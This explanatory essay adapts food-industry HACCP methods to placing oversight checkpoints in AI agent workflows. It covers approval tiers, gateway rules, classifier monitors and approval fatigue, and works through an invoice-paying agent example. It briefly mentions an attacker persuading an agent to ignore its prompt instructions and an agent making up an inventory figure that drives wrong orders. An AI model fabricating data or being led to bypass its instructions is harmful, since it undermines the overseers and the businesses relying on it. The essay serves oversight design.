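# Choosing where to put oversight checkpoints in AI agent workflows with critical control point methods

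## Agent workflows and the problem of where to check them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, screen job applications and pay bills. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious, and nobody has time to review every step. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to choose a few points where a person or an automated check will examine the work and stop it if necessary. Food manufacturers and chemical companies faced a similar choice decades ago. Food companies use HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) to pick the production steps where control is essential. Chemical companies use process hazard analysis, the systematic study of how an industrial process could cause harm and which safeguards prevent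 it. Both methods start from a process that people can diagram before it begins. An agent's work is harder to diagram in advance, and how well the methods apply to it is an open question.

### Agents, runs and workflows

The EU's AI Act does not define agents, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They characterise agents by what they do: plan a task and split it into parts, use outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without asking permission for each, change things in other systems, and adjust the plan based on the results.

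The tools matter most for safety, because a language model on its own only produces text. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, for instance to search a mailbox for a certain sender, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose its next call. Some calls only read information, while others write to a database, send a message or move money.

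A workflow is the sequence of steps that agents, software and people carry out to take a task from input to result, and a run is one execution of it. Two runs on the same input can differ, because the model may word a search differently, skip a lookup or try another tool after an error. How much they differ depends partly on the design. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space (the tools it may use and its permissions on them) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself what to do next). An agent with a payment tool and a strict written procedure has a dangerous action-space but little autonomy. According to IMDA, most company deployments mix fixed rules with some freedom for the agent.

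### Kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a place in a workflow where a person or an automated check examines the work and can stop or change it. In the most familiar kind, human approval, the agent pauses before an action, shows a person what it proposes, and continues only if that person agrees. People can also do more than approve or reject. IMDA suggests that they edit an agent's plan before it starts work, and that they write down their reasons before deciding on a high-risk action.

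An automated rule needs no person at the moment of action, because software between the agent and the tool checks each call against fixed conditions and refuses any that break them. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. The human resources director caps the total bank transfer before each monthly run, and every action passes through secure hardware that blocks anything outside the limits. Such a rule is quick and consistent, provided somebody can write the condition down. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker, since the agent may "forget" it or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. IMDA prefers access controls that make the forbidden call impossible.

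Where nobody can write the condition down, a second model can judge the proposed action. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to allow or block the small share of actions not already covered by a list of permitted commands or by a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. A model in this role can make inconsistent decisions about the same action. Cursor's engineers ran the same cases through the classifier repeatedly, and a case that it allowed six times and blocked four usually pointed to vague instructions, which they then tightened.

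Reviewers can check an agent's work after it has acted. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's collection of cases, lets its agent handle password resets and access requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks.

Whether a check can stop harm depends more on its position in the workflow than on who or what does the checking. Human approval, an automated rule and a second model can all prevent a harmful action if the tool call cannot run until they approve it. The same second model can only detect the harm if it reads the logs a day later. Live monitoring falls between the two because a person or program can interrupt the run, but the agent may act before they respond. Detection is still useful when someone can reverse the action, and Dayos limits its fortnightly audit to requests where this is possible. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026)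 report a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can reverse as a unit. This would help with changes to a database but not with an email that a customer has already read.

### Why not check everything, or only the result

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a day of 50 steps each, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each step. Checking every step would mean 50,000 checks a day, which would take about 417 hours, or a full day's work for 52 people. The agent would also have to wait for each check. If each wait lasted five minutes, a single run would be idle for more than four hours.

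Those 52 people would not stay attentive either. If 99 steps in 100 are sound, a reviewer approves 99 harmless actions for every one worth stopping. Bengio and colleagues report that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, both told a US government consultation about approval fatigue, in which people who see confirmation prompts all day begin to approve them without looking. Adding checks can therefore lead people to review less.

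Inspecting only the finished result is far cheaper, and it fails for a different reason. Take a task of 50 steps in which each step has a 99% chance of going right, given that every step before it went right. The chance of a run with no error at all is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. The other 40% of runs contain at least one mistake. To get 95% of runs through without an error, the company would need about 99.9% reliability at each step. The calculation leaves out recovery: agents often notice a mistake and put it right, so more than 60% of runs may end well. It also leaves out how bad the remaining runs are. A mistake can spread, and IMDA gives the example of an agent in supply chain management that makes up an inventory figure, after which later steps order far too much stock or far too little.

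A perfect inspector at the end of the run would find every one of these mistakes, but by then the agent might have deleted files, sent messages or paid money, all of which IMDA counts as irreversible. Such actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to the software vendor Cosmic. But almost half of the tool calls in that data were for software engineering, and programmers keep old versions of their code and can usually go back to them. Finance and accounting made up 4%. An agent that pays bills takes an irreversible action in every successful run, so the low average should not reassure its owner much.

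### How organisations place checkpoints in 2026

The usual approach is to sort an agent's actions into tiers and focus human review on the top tier. Bengio and colleagues describe the principle in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They argue that because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, they should make decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Operators can relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable.

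IMDA turns this into four triggers for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, with payments among the named examples;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

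Cloud providers have built much the same idea into their products. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically, keeps an operator informed of medium-risk actions as they proceed, and requires explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS recommends that customers enforce the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent cannot act before getting any required approval. An automated filter removes clear policy violations before they reach a human, and a request that nobody answers in time passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.

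For example, before Dayos handed its internal IT requests to an agent, the company scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests automatically. For another 30%, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. The third question is a sensible addition because an approval step is of little use if the reviewer cannot judge what the agent proposes.

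European law is less specific about where checkpoints go. Article 14 of the AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely. The article prescribes a particular checkpoint only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

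Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Singapore is still adding to its guidance. In July 2026 its financial regulator proposed safeguards for agents in financial services, which could mean more checks before an agent carries out a task (CNA, *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services*, 2026). In October the government said existing guidelines cover the risks of agents while it reviews its safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). A week later it released a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and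 the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026).

### What the tiers leave open

Tiers rank actions, so a company can use them to identify which ones need approval, such as a payment or a large order. The natural place for that approval is just before the action, which in theory is also the best place. Suppose that step 40 of the 50-step task is the irreversible one. With 99% reliability per step, 32% of runs contain a mistake before that step, and a perfect check immediately before it would catch them all. If the company put its one perfect check after step 10 instead, new mistakes in the next 29 steps would affect 25% of runs before they reached step 40.

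Some mistakes become harder for a reviewer to see as the run goes on. In IMDA's supply chain example, the manager who approves the order sees a product, a quantity and a price. The agent calculated the quantity correctly from a wrong stock figure. Someone who compared that figure with the warehouse system when the agent first used it would have caught the mistake in seconds, but the manager would have to redo the agent's work to find it. Ranking actions by risk puts the order in the top tier and the stock lookup in the bottom tier, with the harmless lookups.

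Some companies do place checks upstream. The Singapore bank OCBC has an agentic system that drafts memos on the source of a client's wealth, and staff review its reading of the financial documents as well as the finished memo. That seems a good choice, but IMDA presents it as one company's practice and gives no procedure for other companies to work out where to put their own checks. The nearest thing in IMDA's guidance is taint tracing, in which analysts map a system's workflows to see where untrusted data could travel. Taint tracing is meant to find routes for an attacker, so it would not reveal an accidental misreading of a trusted document. Bengio and colleagues list identifying sources of risk in agents as an open problem. A company can therefore learn from the current rules which actions to worry about, but not which earlier step to check.

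### An agent that pays invoices

An agent that pays a company's invoices is a useful example because the task is ordinary and the harm is easy to measure in money. Nannini and colleagues include such agents in their survey of common deployments. The agents extract data from invoices, compare it with purchase orders, route invoices for approval and trigger payments. In their analysis, finance agents are high-risk under the AI Act if they assess creditworthiness, so Article 14 would not bind a company whose agent only pays its suppliers. Under IMDA's guidance, which lists payments among the irreversible actions, a person would approve the release of the money.

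The agent in this example works for a company that buys from many suppliers and receives their invoices by email. The agent's workflow has seven steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What it reads or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice email | Opens the message and its attachment | Reads text that comes from outside the company |
| 2. Extract the details | Picks out the payee, the amount and the bank details | Creates the data that later steps use |
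| 3. Match the purchase order | Looks for the order that the invoice refers to and compares the two | Reads the purchasing system |
| 4. Update the supplier record | Enters any new details, such as a changed address or bank account | Changes the company's stored record of the supplier |
| 5. Prepare the payment | Fills in a payment instruction | Creates a draft in the payment system |
| 6. Release the payment | Sends the instruction to the bank | Moves money out of the company |
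| 7. Write the ledger entry | Records the payment in the accounts | Changes the company's books |

The company gives the agent these steps as a written procedure, and the agent decides which tool calls to make within each step. A clean invoice from a regular supplier may take ten calls, while one with a missing order number may take thirty, including searches through old emails and a message asking the supplier for the number.

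## How HACCP chooses critical control points

The guidance on agents leaves open which step in a process people should control, given a known harm. Food manufacturers have a written procedure for deciding this, which grew out of an attempt to make safe food for astronauts.

### From testing food to controlling the process

In 1959 Pillsbury, an American food company, became a contractor for the US space programme and began work on cube-sized foods that would not crumble in zero gravity. The food also had to be free of dangerous bacteria, because illness in the capsule would endanger the mission. Howard Bauman, a microbiologist, led the work at Pillsbury, together with scientists at the US Army laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, and Paul Lachance of NASA, who set strict limits on bacteria. Manufacturers usually showed that food met such limits by testing the finished product. *Happy 50th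 Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) reports that they had to test so much of it that little was left to use.

Laboratories destroy the portions they test, and a small sample will usually miss a rare contaminant. Suppose that one portion in 1,000 contains dangerous bacteria. If a laboratory tests n random portions, its chance of finding at least one bad portion is

1 − 0.999^n

With 60 portions, one of the larger sample sizes in standard sampling plans, the chance is about 6%. For a 95% chance, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000. Even that is optimistic, because bacteria can cluster in one part of a batch and test methods are imperfect, as Peterz points out in *The role of validation, verification and microbiological sampling in a food safety management system*. So although a positive result is informative, a negative one doesn't guarantee that the batch is uncontaminated.

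William Sperber, who joined Pillsbury as a microbiologist in 1972, describes a thought experiment in *Shifting the Emphasis from Product Testing to Process Testing* (Food Safety Magazine, 2010). A company tests up to 60 samples from each of 1,000 truckloads of raw minced beef and finds bacteria in ten loads. Sperber thinks the ten are probably no different from the other 990, because every load carries a little contamination and the samples happened to hit it in ten of them. The company would run as many as 60,000 tests, destroy ten loads, and sell 990 that are about as risky.

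Pillsbury and NASA took their alternative from engineering. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office told contractors to find and control potential points of failure in critical systems. Its guidelines drew on failure mode and effects analysis, a military method in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the consequences. NASA counted food as critical, so Bauman and Lachance had to treat it like spacecraft hardware. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, they settled on three principles: analyse the process for hazards, find the points where people can control them, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. NASA also required detailed records.

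Pillsbury presented HACCP at a national conference in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canning industry asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for safety regulations. Pillsbury trained the FDA's inspectors in 1972, and the FDA issued rules for canned food in 1973. Pillsbury soon added critical limits and corrective actions to the original three principles. Expert committees added verification and record-keeping in 1992, bringing the total to seven principles.

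Two documents now describe the full method. *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) comes from the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises US government agencies. *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) comes from Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies. Codex revised its text in 2020 and added a new decision tree in 2022. It is now aligning its other hygiene texts with this one, according to FAO's *Safety, science, and standardization*.

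### Describing the process first

Before it analyses any hazard, a company assembles a team, describes the food, identifies who will eat it and how, draws a flow diagram of the process, and checks the diagram on site.

NACMCF says the team should include experts in fields such as engineering, sanitation and microbiology, as well as people who work on the line, because they know how the operation varies. It warns that a plan written entirely by outsiders may be wrong or incomplete. The team describes the food's ingredients, processing, storage and distribution. It also describes how the food will be used, because food that is safe for one group can be dangerous for another, such as hospital patients. Later, in the hazard analysis, the team must also allow for known misuse. Codex Alimentarius gives the example of a soup mix that is meant to be cooked but that many people stir into a cold dip.

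The flow diagram can be a simple set of blocks. It has to cover every step under the company's control, including where water, ingredients and packaging enter, any work by outside firms, and rework, in which the plant feeds imperfect product back into the line. Large operations can split the diagram into linked modules.

Then someone who knows the operation compares the diagram with what people do. Codex calls for this comparison at all stages and hours of operation. For instance, the night shift may return broken patties to the mixer, and the diagram may not show that loop. The team works through the diagram step by step for the rest of the analysis, so it will never consider the hazards of a step that is missing.

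### The seven principles

The team then applies the seven principles, here in the order and approximate wording of the current Codex text:

1. Analyse the hazards and identify measures to control them.
2. Determine the critical control points.
3. Set validated critical limits.
4. Monitor the critical control points.
5. Decide in advance what to do when monitoring reveals a deviation.
6. Validate the plan, then verify that the system works as intended.
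7. Document the procedures and keep records.

NACMCF's 1997 list has the same order as the Codex list. The main difference is that in 2020 Codex added the word "validated" to the third principle and explicit validation to the sixth, as Surak (2021) explains in *Codex Principles of Food Hygiene 3.0*.

The hazard analysis has two stages. In the first, the team brainstorms everything that could make the food harmful at each step. Codex guidance calls for specific entries that include the cause, such as "metal from broken blades after chopping" rather than just "metal". In the second stage, the team judges how likely each hazard is without control and how severe the harm would be, and keeps only the significant hazards.

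The first plant makes frozen cooked beef patties. Raw beef is very unlikely to contain the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, but the illness can kill children and elderly people. *Salmonella* is moderately likely. The team puts both in the plan. The second plant cooks and bones chicken, and workers' hands may leave *Staphylococcus aureus* on the meat. This bacterium causes illness through a toxin, which becomes a problem only after the bacteria multiply to about a million per gram. Contamination may be more common here than in the beef plant, but the team leaves the hazard out of the plan because the harm is moderate and the plant's usual careful handling and rapid freezing already make that much growth unlikely.

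NACMCF calls a thorough hazard analysis the key to an effective plan. If the team overlooks a significant hazard at this stage, the later principles will not correct the omission, however carefully staff follow the plan.

### Four questions for each step

For each significant hazard, the team must decide which steps are critical control points. Codex offers a four-question decision tree, which the team applies to every step where it has identified the hazard.

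| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? | This step is not a CCP | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Do specific control measures for the hazard exist at this step? | Go to question 3 | This step is not a CCP; evaluate later steps |
| 3. Will a later step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? | The later step should be a CCP | Go to question 4 |
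| 4. Can this step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? | This step is a CCP | Modify the step, process or product, then repeat the hazard analysis |

For *Salmonella* in the beef patties, the team starts where the raw meat arrives. Hygiene and chilling slow the bacteria but do not remove those already in the meat, so the answer to question 1 is no. If the plant tests samples of incoming meat, it has a specific measure at that step, and the answer to question 2 is yes. Cooking will kill the bacteria later, so the answer to question 3 is also yes, and the team moves on to the cooking step. There, the answer to question 1 is again no, and the answer to question 2 is yes because heat is a specific measure. The plant freezes the patties after cooking, but freezing does not reliably kill *Salmonella*, so the answer to question 3 is no. Cooking can kill the bacteria,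 so it becomes the CCP.

Question 3 has the most influence on where the control goes. Under this question, the control belongs at the latest step that can reduce the hazard to an acceptable level, because a later control also deals with contamination that enters on the way. When the agent ordered stock from a made-up inventory figure, the manager who approved the order could not have recognised the wrong figure, so the answer to question 3 at the stock lookup is no. If someone can compare the figure with the warehouse system at that point, the answer to question 4 is yes, and the lookup becomes the CCP even though it is in the bottom risk tier.

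Sometimes no single step is enough to control a hazard. Some bacteria form spores that survive cooking, so a plant may need heat to kill the active cells and rapid cooling to stop the spores from growing. Someone who applied question 4 literally to the cooking step would answer no and start redesigning the process. A Codex footnote avoids this by making both steps CCPs when their measures work in combination against the same hazard. The plant then has to set limits and monitor at each step, and it cannot treat one as a backup for the other because the food is unsafe if either fails.

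Codex says that a company should change the product or process if no step or combination of steps can control a significant hazard. The food safety professor Dean Cliver recalls in IFT's *HACCP Is Dead* that the space programme likewise excluded any food without an adequate CCP. Its CCPs had to prevent or eliminate the hazard, often by irradiation. Cliver objects to the later definition, used by both NACMCF and Codex, because it also accepts a step that reduces the hazard to an acceptable level. He argues that companies redefined the control when they could not eliminate a hazard, and that this usually worked until the next outbreak.

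The criticism has some force for raw minced beef, where the plant has no cooking step and Cliver would require irradiation. But a rule that controls must eliminate the hazard would be hard to apply everywhere, because many useful controls only reduce a risk. The looser definition needs an acceptable level that the company sets before it looks at what its controls can achieve. Otherwise the company can always choose a level that gives the answer it wants to the last question in the decision tree.

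The Codex Committee on Food Hygiene's *Proposed Draft Decision Tree* (2021) records problems with an earlier draft of the tree, in which the team had to ask whether contamination could occur or increase beyond acceptable levels at the step. In milk pasteurisation, the bacteria are already in the raw milk and do not increase during heating, so a user who took the question literally would answer no and wrongly conclude that pasteurisation was not a CCP. The drafters dropped that question, along with one about whether control was necessary at the step for safety, because users could answer no to the second and dismiss a serious risk.

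Some members also objected to question 1. They argued that it is too late to ask whether general hygiene can deal with a hazard once the hazard analysis has found it significant. The drafters kept the question because some prerequisite programmes, applied with extra attention, can control even a significant hazard. Two commenting bodies thought a decision tree was unnecessary. Codex presents the tree only as an example of a tool, and NACMCF warns that a tree is no substitute for expert knowledge.

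### What makes a control point critical

NACMCF defines a control point as any step where someone can control a biological, chemical or physical factor. A critical control point (CCP) is a step where control is both possible and essential for safety. The same activity can be one or the other depending on what comes after it. Chilling raw beef before cooking is a control point, because cooking will kill the bacteria. Chilling a cooked dish that people will eat cold may be a CCP, because no later step will stop bacteria from multiplying.

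Prerequisite programmes, such as cleaning, pest control, staff training and supplier checks, lower the chance of many hazards across the whole plant, while a CCP controls a particular hazard at a particular step. A few hygiene measures fall in between and need extra attention, such as disinfecting surfaces that touch ready-to-eat food against the bacterium *Listeria*.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. If a cleaner misses part of a wall, the plant corrects the cleaning and usually does nothing about the food, though Codex leaves room for exceptions, such as a failure to clean equipment between products with different allergens. If the oven runs too cold, the plant always has to act on the food itself, following a procedure it wrote in advance. Codex also expects scientific validation of the control at a CCP, while for a cleaning product it is generally enough to follow the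 manufacturer's instructions.

A company gains little by labelling every useful check a critical control point (CCP). Each CCP requires limits, monitoring, written corrective actions and records, and HACCP is supposed to concentrate that effort where a failure could let unsafe food through. HACCP also depends on the prerequisites already being in place. For example, if heat kills a fixed share of the bacteria in a patty, the number that survive depends on how many were there at the start.

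### Turning "cook it properly" into limits

A critical limit is a value that separates acceptable from unacceptable operation at a CCP. To find one for the beef patties, NACMCF's team needs to know roughly how many bacteria the raw patties contain, how well those bacteria resist heat, what affects how a patty heats, and which part heats most slowly.

The team starts from a target for how many bacteria cooking must kill, such as NACMCF's example of a 5D reduction in *Salmonella*. One D is a tenfold reduction, so 5D leaves one cell in 100,000. Cooking would then leave an average of one surviving cell per hundred patties if each raw patty contained 1,000 cells, and one per patty if each contained 100,000. The same cooking step can therefore be adequate for lightly contaminated meat but inadequate for heavily contaminated meat.

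In the example, the team concludes that the patties need heat treatment equivalent to 155°F (about 68°C) for 16 seconds. That condition applies inside the patty, where the staff of a fast-moving line cannot easily measure it every time. The first plant in the example therefore controls the conditions that determine the inside temperature:

- **Oven temperature.** A cooler oven heats the centre more slowly.
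- **Humidity.** Moist air passes more heat to the patty, and less heat is lost to evaporation.
- **Belt speed.** The speed of the conveyor belt fixes the time in the oven. In a 30-foot oven, a belt moving at 10 feet a minute gives a patty three minutes, while 12 feet a minute gives it only two and a half.
- **Patty thickness.** Heat has to travel to the centre, and the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the thickness. A patty 10% too thick needs about 21% longer.

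The plant also fixes the composition, for instance all beef, because other ingredients can change how the patty heats. NACMCF leaves the values for all these limits blank, so each plant has to find its own. The plant has to meet all the limits together, because an oven at the right temperature will still undercook the patties if the belt runs too fast.

A second plant in the example measures the inside temperature of patties as they leave the oven and uses 155°F for 16 seconds as its critical limits. This is more direct because it does not rely on a calculated link between the oven settings and the temperature of the meat. But unless the plant measures every patty, its readings cover only the ones it samples. The first plant can record its oven temperature and belt speed continuously, and those readings apply to everything on the belt. NACMCF accepts both approaches.

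Plants also set operating limits, which people easily confuse with critical limits. NACMCF uses the term for limits that exist for reasons other than safety. Suppose the critical minimum for the oven is 400°F, but the plant aims for 420°F because customers like a browner patty. Patties cooked at 410°F are pale but safe, while a reading of 395°F is a deviation and the plant has to hold the patties. The gap between the two limits also helps with safety, because an operator who sees 410°F has time to adjust the oven before it reaches the critical limit. Both NACMCF and Codex advise staff to make such adjustments when readings drift towards a critical limit.

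### Why a thermometer can replace a test for bacteria

The danger in the patties is bacteria, but the plant monitors temperature, time and thickness, mainly because it can measure them quickly. A laboratory test for *Salmonella* typically takes a day or more, and by then the line has made and packed many more patties. A thermometer gives a reading while the plant can still stop the belt. Testing also has the sampling problem that troubled Pillsbury and NASA, because a few tests will usually miss rare contamination. NACMCF warns that inadequate sampling can create a false sense of security.

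Long before HACCP, dairies relied on controlled heating instead of testing milk for dangerous bacteria. The first American ordinance on pasteurised milk, in 1923, relied on heating milk to a set temperature and holding it there for a set time. Food Safety Magazine notes that dairies do not have to test the pasteurised milk for dangerous bacteria. They count harmless or less harmful bacteria as a sign of whether the heating worked and whether anyone contaminated the milk afterwards.

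A fast measurement is a safe replacement only if it reliably predicts what matters, and for the patties, showing this takes two kinds of evidence. Scientific studies must show that 155°F for 16 seconds kills enough of the relevant bacteria, and measurements in the plant must show that the chosen oven settings deliver that heat to every patty, including the thickest one in the coldest part of the oven. Both are needed because the target could be too low or the oven could heat unevenly.

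American meat regulators make the same division. *HACCP Systems Validation* (Silverman, 2015), a US Department of Agriculture training presentation, separates the scientific support for a plan's design from the data on how the plan is carried out in the plant. Codex lets a company rely on published literature, official guidance or a manufacturer's studies instead of doing all the research itself, provided that the results fit its own product and process. A roasting time from one type of oven, for example, may not suit another.

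A plant can still use the slow tests on some finished patties to check whether the whole system is working, since it does not need those results before the next patty leaves the oven. If the tests find *Salmonella* although every temperature reading was within limits, the plant knows that either the readings no longer reliably show that cooking made the patties safe, or bacteria reached the food after cooking. For an agent, the hard part may be finding a quick measurement backed by this kind of evidence.

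### Validation, monitoring and verification

In HACCP, these three words refer to different work done at different times, though people often use them interchangeably. The differences are easier to see in the beef patty example.

| Activity | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Before and during the plan's introduction, and again after important changes | Experts show that the cooking target kills enough bacteria and that the oven settings achieve it |
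| Monitoring | During production, continuously if possible | A line worker or instrument records oven temperature and belt speed |
| Verification | On a schedule once the plan is in use | Another employee calibrates the thermometers and reviews the records |

Validation, monitoring and verification can each succeed while another fails. If the team set the minimum oven temperature too low, a reviewer would find every reading in the monitoring records within its limit, but the patties would still be undercooked. Proper validation would have caught this. If the limit is right but the thermometer reads ten degrees too high, validation will not help, because the plan is sound. The worker who does the monitoring writes down wrong numbers in good faith, and the plant discovers the fault only when someone calibrates the thermometer as part of verification. Codex says that someone other than the worker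 who does the monitoring should do this.

NACMCF treats validation as part of verification. According to Surak, Codex has separated the two since 2008. The separation seems clearer, because evidence that a plan can work is different from evidence that people are carrying it out.

Monitoring matters only if a bad reading leads to action. For each CCP, the plan specifies what staff will do after a deviation and who is responsible. They have to bring the process back under control, set aside the affected food, decide whether to reprocess, divert or destroy it, and look for the cause. The interval between readings determines how much food is in doubt. If a line makes 100 patties a minute and a worker checks the belt speed every hour, a bad reading puts up to 6,000 patties on hold, because the fault could have begun just after the last good reading. With continuous monitoring, staff would need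 to hold only the patties produced while the belt was too fast.

In NACMCF's sample schedule, someone checks the monitoring as often as once per shift, quality assurance staff review the records monthly, and independent experts examine the whole system yearly. The experts review the hazard analysis and compare the flow diagrams with the plant again, since people make small changes to a process without telling the HACCP team. A new ingredient, a new machine or an unexplained failure can also require new validation. For example, a plant that switches to a thicker patty cannot rely on an old study to justify its belt speed, even if every oven reading has been within limits.

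## What HACCP achieved and how it failed

In 1996 the United States made HACCP compulsory in meat and poultry plants. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency that inspects those plants, phased the rule in between January 1998 and January 2000. FSIS tested raw meat for *Salmonella* before and after the change, which gives some evidence of what the method achieved. Some plants had outbreaks even though they had passed their audits and inspections.

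### Cleaner meat, and an argument about illness

The best-known estimate comes from a 2012 study by Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS, who used contamination data and public health records to model illness from broilers (chickens raised for meat). They estimated that chicken caused at least 190,000 fewer cases of salmonellosis in 2000 than in 1995, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. The share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% over the same years. Later improvements were much smaller (Food Safety News, *HACCP credited for reducing Salmonella cases from chicken*, 2012).

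The estimate compares one year with another, so it cannot separate the effect of HACCP from the effects of other changes between those years. For example, the 1996 rule that required HACCP plans also set performance standards, which limit how many of a plant's samples may test positive for *Salmonella* but let the plant decide how to meet the limit.

*The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) reproduces FSIS's test results for several products as the percentage of samples that contained *Salmonella*.

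| Product | Before the 1996 rule | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Pig carcasses | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Minced beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Minced turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 23.2 |

By 2005 chicken had lost about two thirds of its improvement, while minced beef had kept improving. FSIS warns against comparing these years directly, because weather, season and plant location all affect the results. But the chicken figure rose in four of the five years after 2000, which weather alone is unlikely to explain.

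A much larger data set shows a similar pattern. *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 650,000 FSIS samples from 2000 to 2018 with about 100,000 samples that the FDA collected from shops. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between products and over time. Williams and colleagues say they cannot identify the causes from these data.

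The poultry industry's trade press objected that human illness had not fallen, as it should have if meat had become cleaner. WATTAgNet's *New salmonella, campylobacter performance standards for poultry lack scientific foundation* cites government figures in which human *Salmonella* illness stayed flat for 20 years. FSIS answered in May 2011 that total illness is the wrong comparison for a single food, because a rise in cases from other foods can hide a fall in cases from that one. For example, if chicken causes 20 of every 100 cases and the plants halve that number, ten extra cases from eggs or vegetables would bring the total back to 100.

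FSIS preferred to compare individual *Salmonella* strains in chicken with the same strains in patients. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* objects that even within a single strain, a rise in illness from one food can offset a fall from another, which seems right. FSIS's answer explains how the rule could have worked even though total illness stayed flat, but it does not show that it did.

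WATTAgNet reports no year-to-year correlation between contamination in chicken and human illness, but it also found none between two measures of contamination in chicken or between two measures of human illness. This weakens the objection, because when two measures of the same thing don't move together, it is not surprising that neither tracks something else. The evidence for cleaner meat is therefore fairly good, at least for some products, while the evidence for fewer illnesses depends much more on modelling.

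### What managers did beyond the plan

Ollinger and Moore tried to separate the effect of the required procedures from the effect of steps that managers chose themselves. They studied 342 plants, mostly with data from 2000, when the HACCP rule already covered the whole industry. For each plant, they had the share of samples with *Salmonella*, its record on the required cleaning and HACCP tasks, and information about its equipment, investments and contracts. They used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed.

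Managers' own actions accounted for about two thirds of the reduction in positive samples, and the required procedures for about one third. In about a quarter of plants, however, the required procedures accounted for at least half of the control, and some plants relied on them entirely. Nearly half of the managers' contribution came from contracts with customers or suppliers, for instance when a large buyer offered a higher price or guaranteed orders in return for stricter control.

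The split is rough. Ollinger and Moore left out any estimate whose direction was the opposite of what they expected, and for cattle their method implied reductions of more than 100%, which is impossible. They also counted actions that plants took to meet the government's performance standards as the managers' own, so the two-thirds figure does not measure what companies would do without regulation.

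In three of the four types of plant, those that failed more of their HACCP tasks had more *Salmonella*, so carrying out the plan seems to matter. The facility checks cover problems such as rodents and raw meat touching cooked meat, but chicken plants with no recorded violations on these checks had significantly more *Salmonella* than those with some. Perhaps their inspectors were less strict, or the checks had little to do with what contaminates chicken.

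All these plants were supposed to have a written plan, so having one cannot explain why some were cleaner than others. A company that writes a plan for its agent's checkpoints should likewise expect the plan's success to depend on how staff carry it out, how much it spends beyond the minimum, and whether outsiders such as customers demand results.

### Good scores before outbreaks

Buyers who cannot watch a supplier's plant usually rely on an auditor, who examines the supplier's records, procedures and premises and judges whether they meet a standard. In a third-party audit, the auditor works for an outside firm, and the supplier usually pays. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) collects cases in which such audits failed badly.

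The best-known case is the Peanut Corporation of America. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB, a food auditing firm, visited its plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated its overall food safety "superior". The company knew in advance when the auditor would come. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. Less than a year later, an outbreak from the company's products had made 691 people ill and killed nine, and the recall covered more than 3,900 products. Federal investigators then found the company's own test records, which showed *Salmonella* in its products as early as June 2007, nine months before the audit. State inspectors had also visited the plant and found only minor problems.

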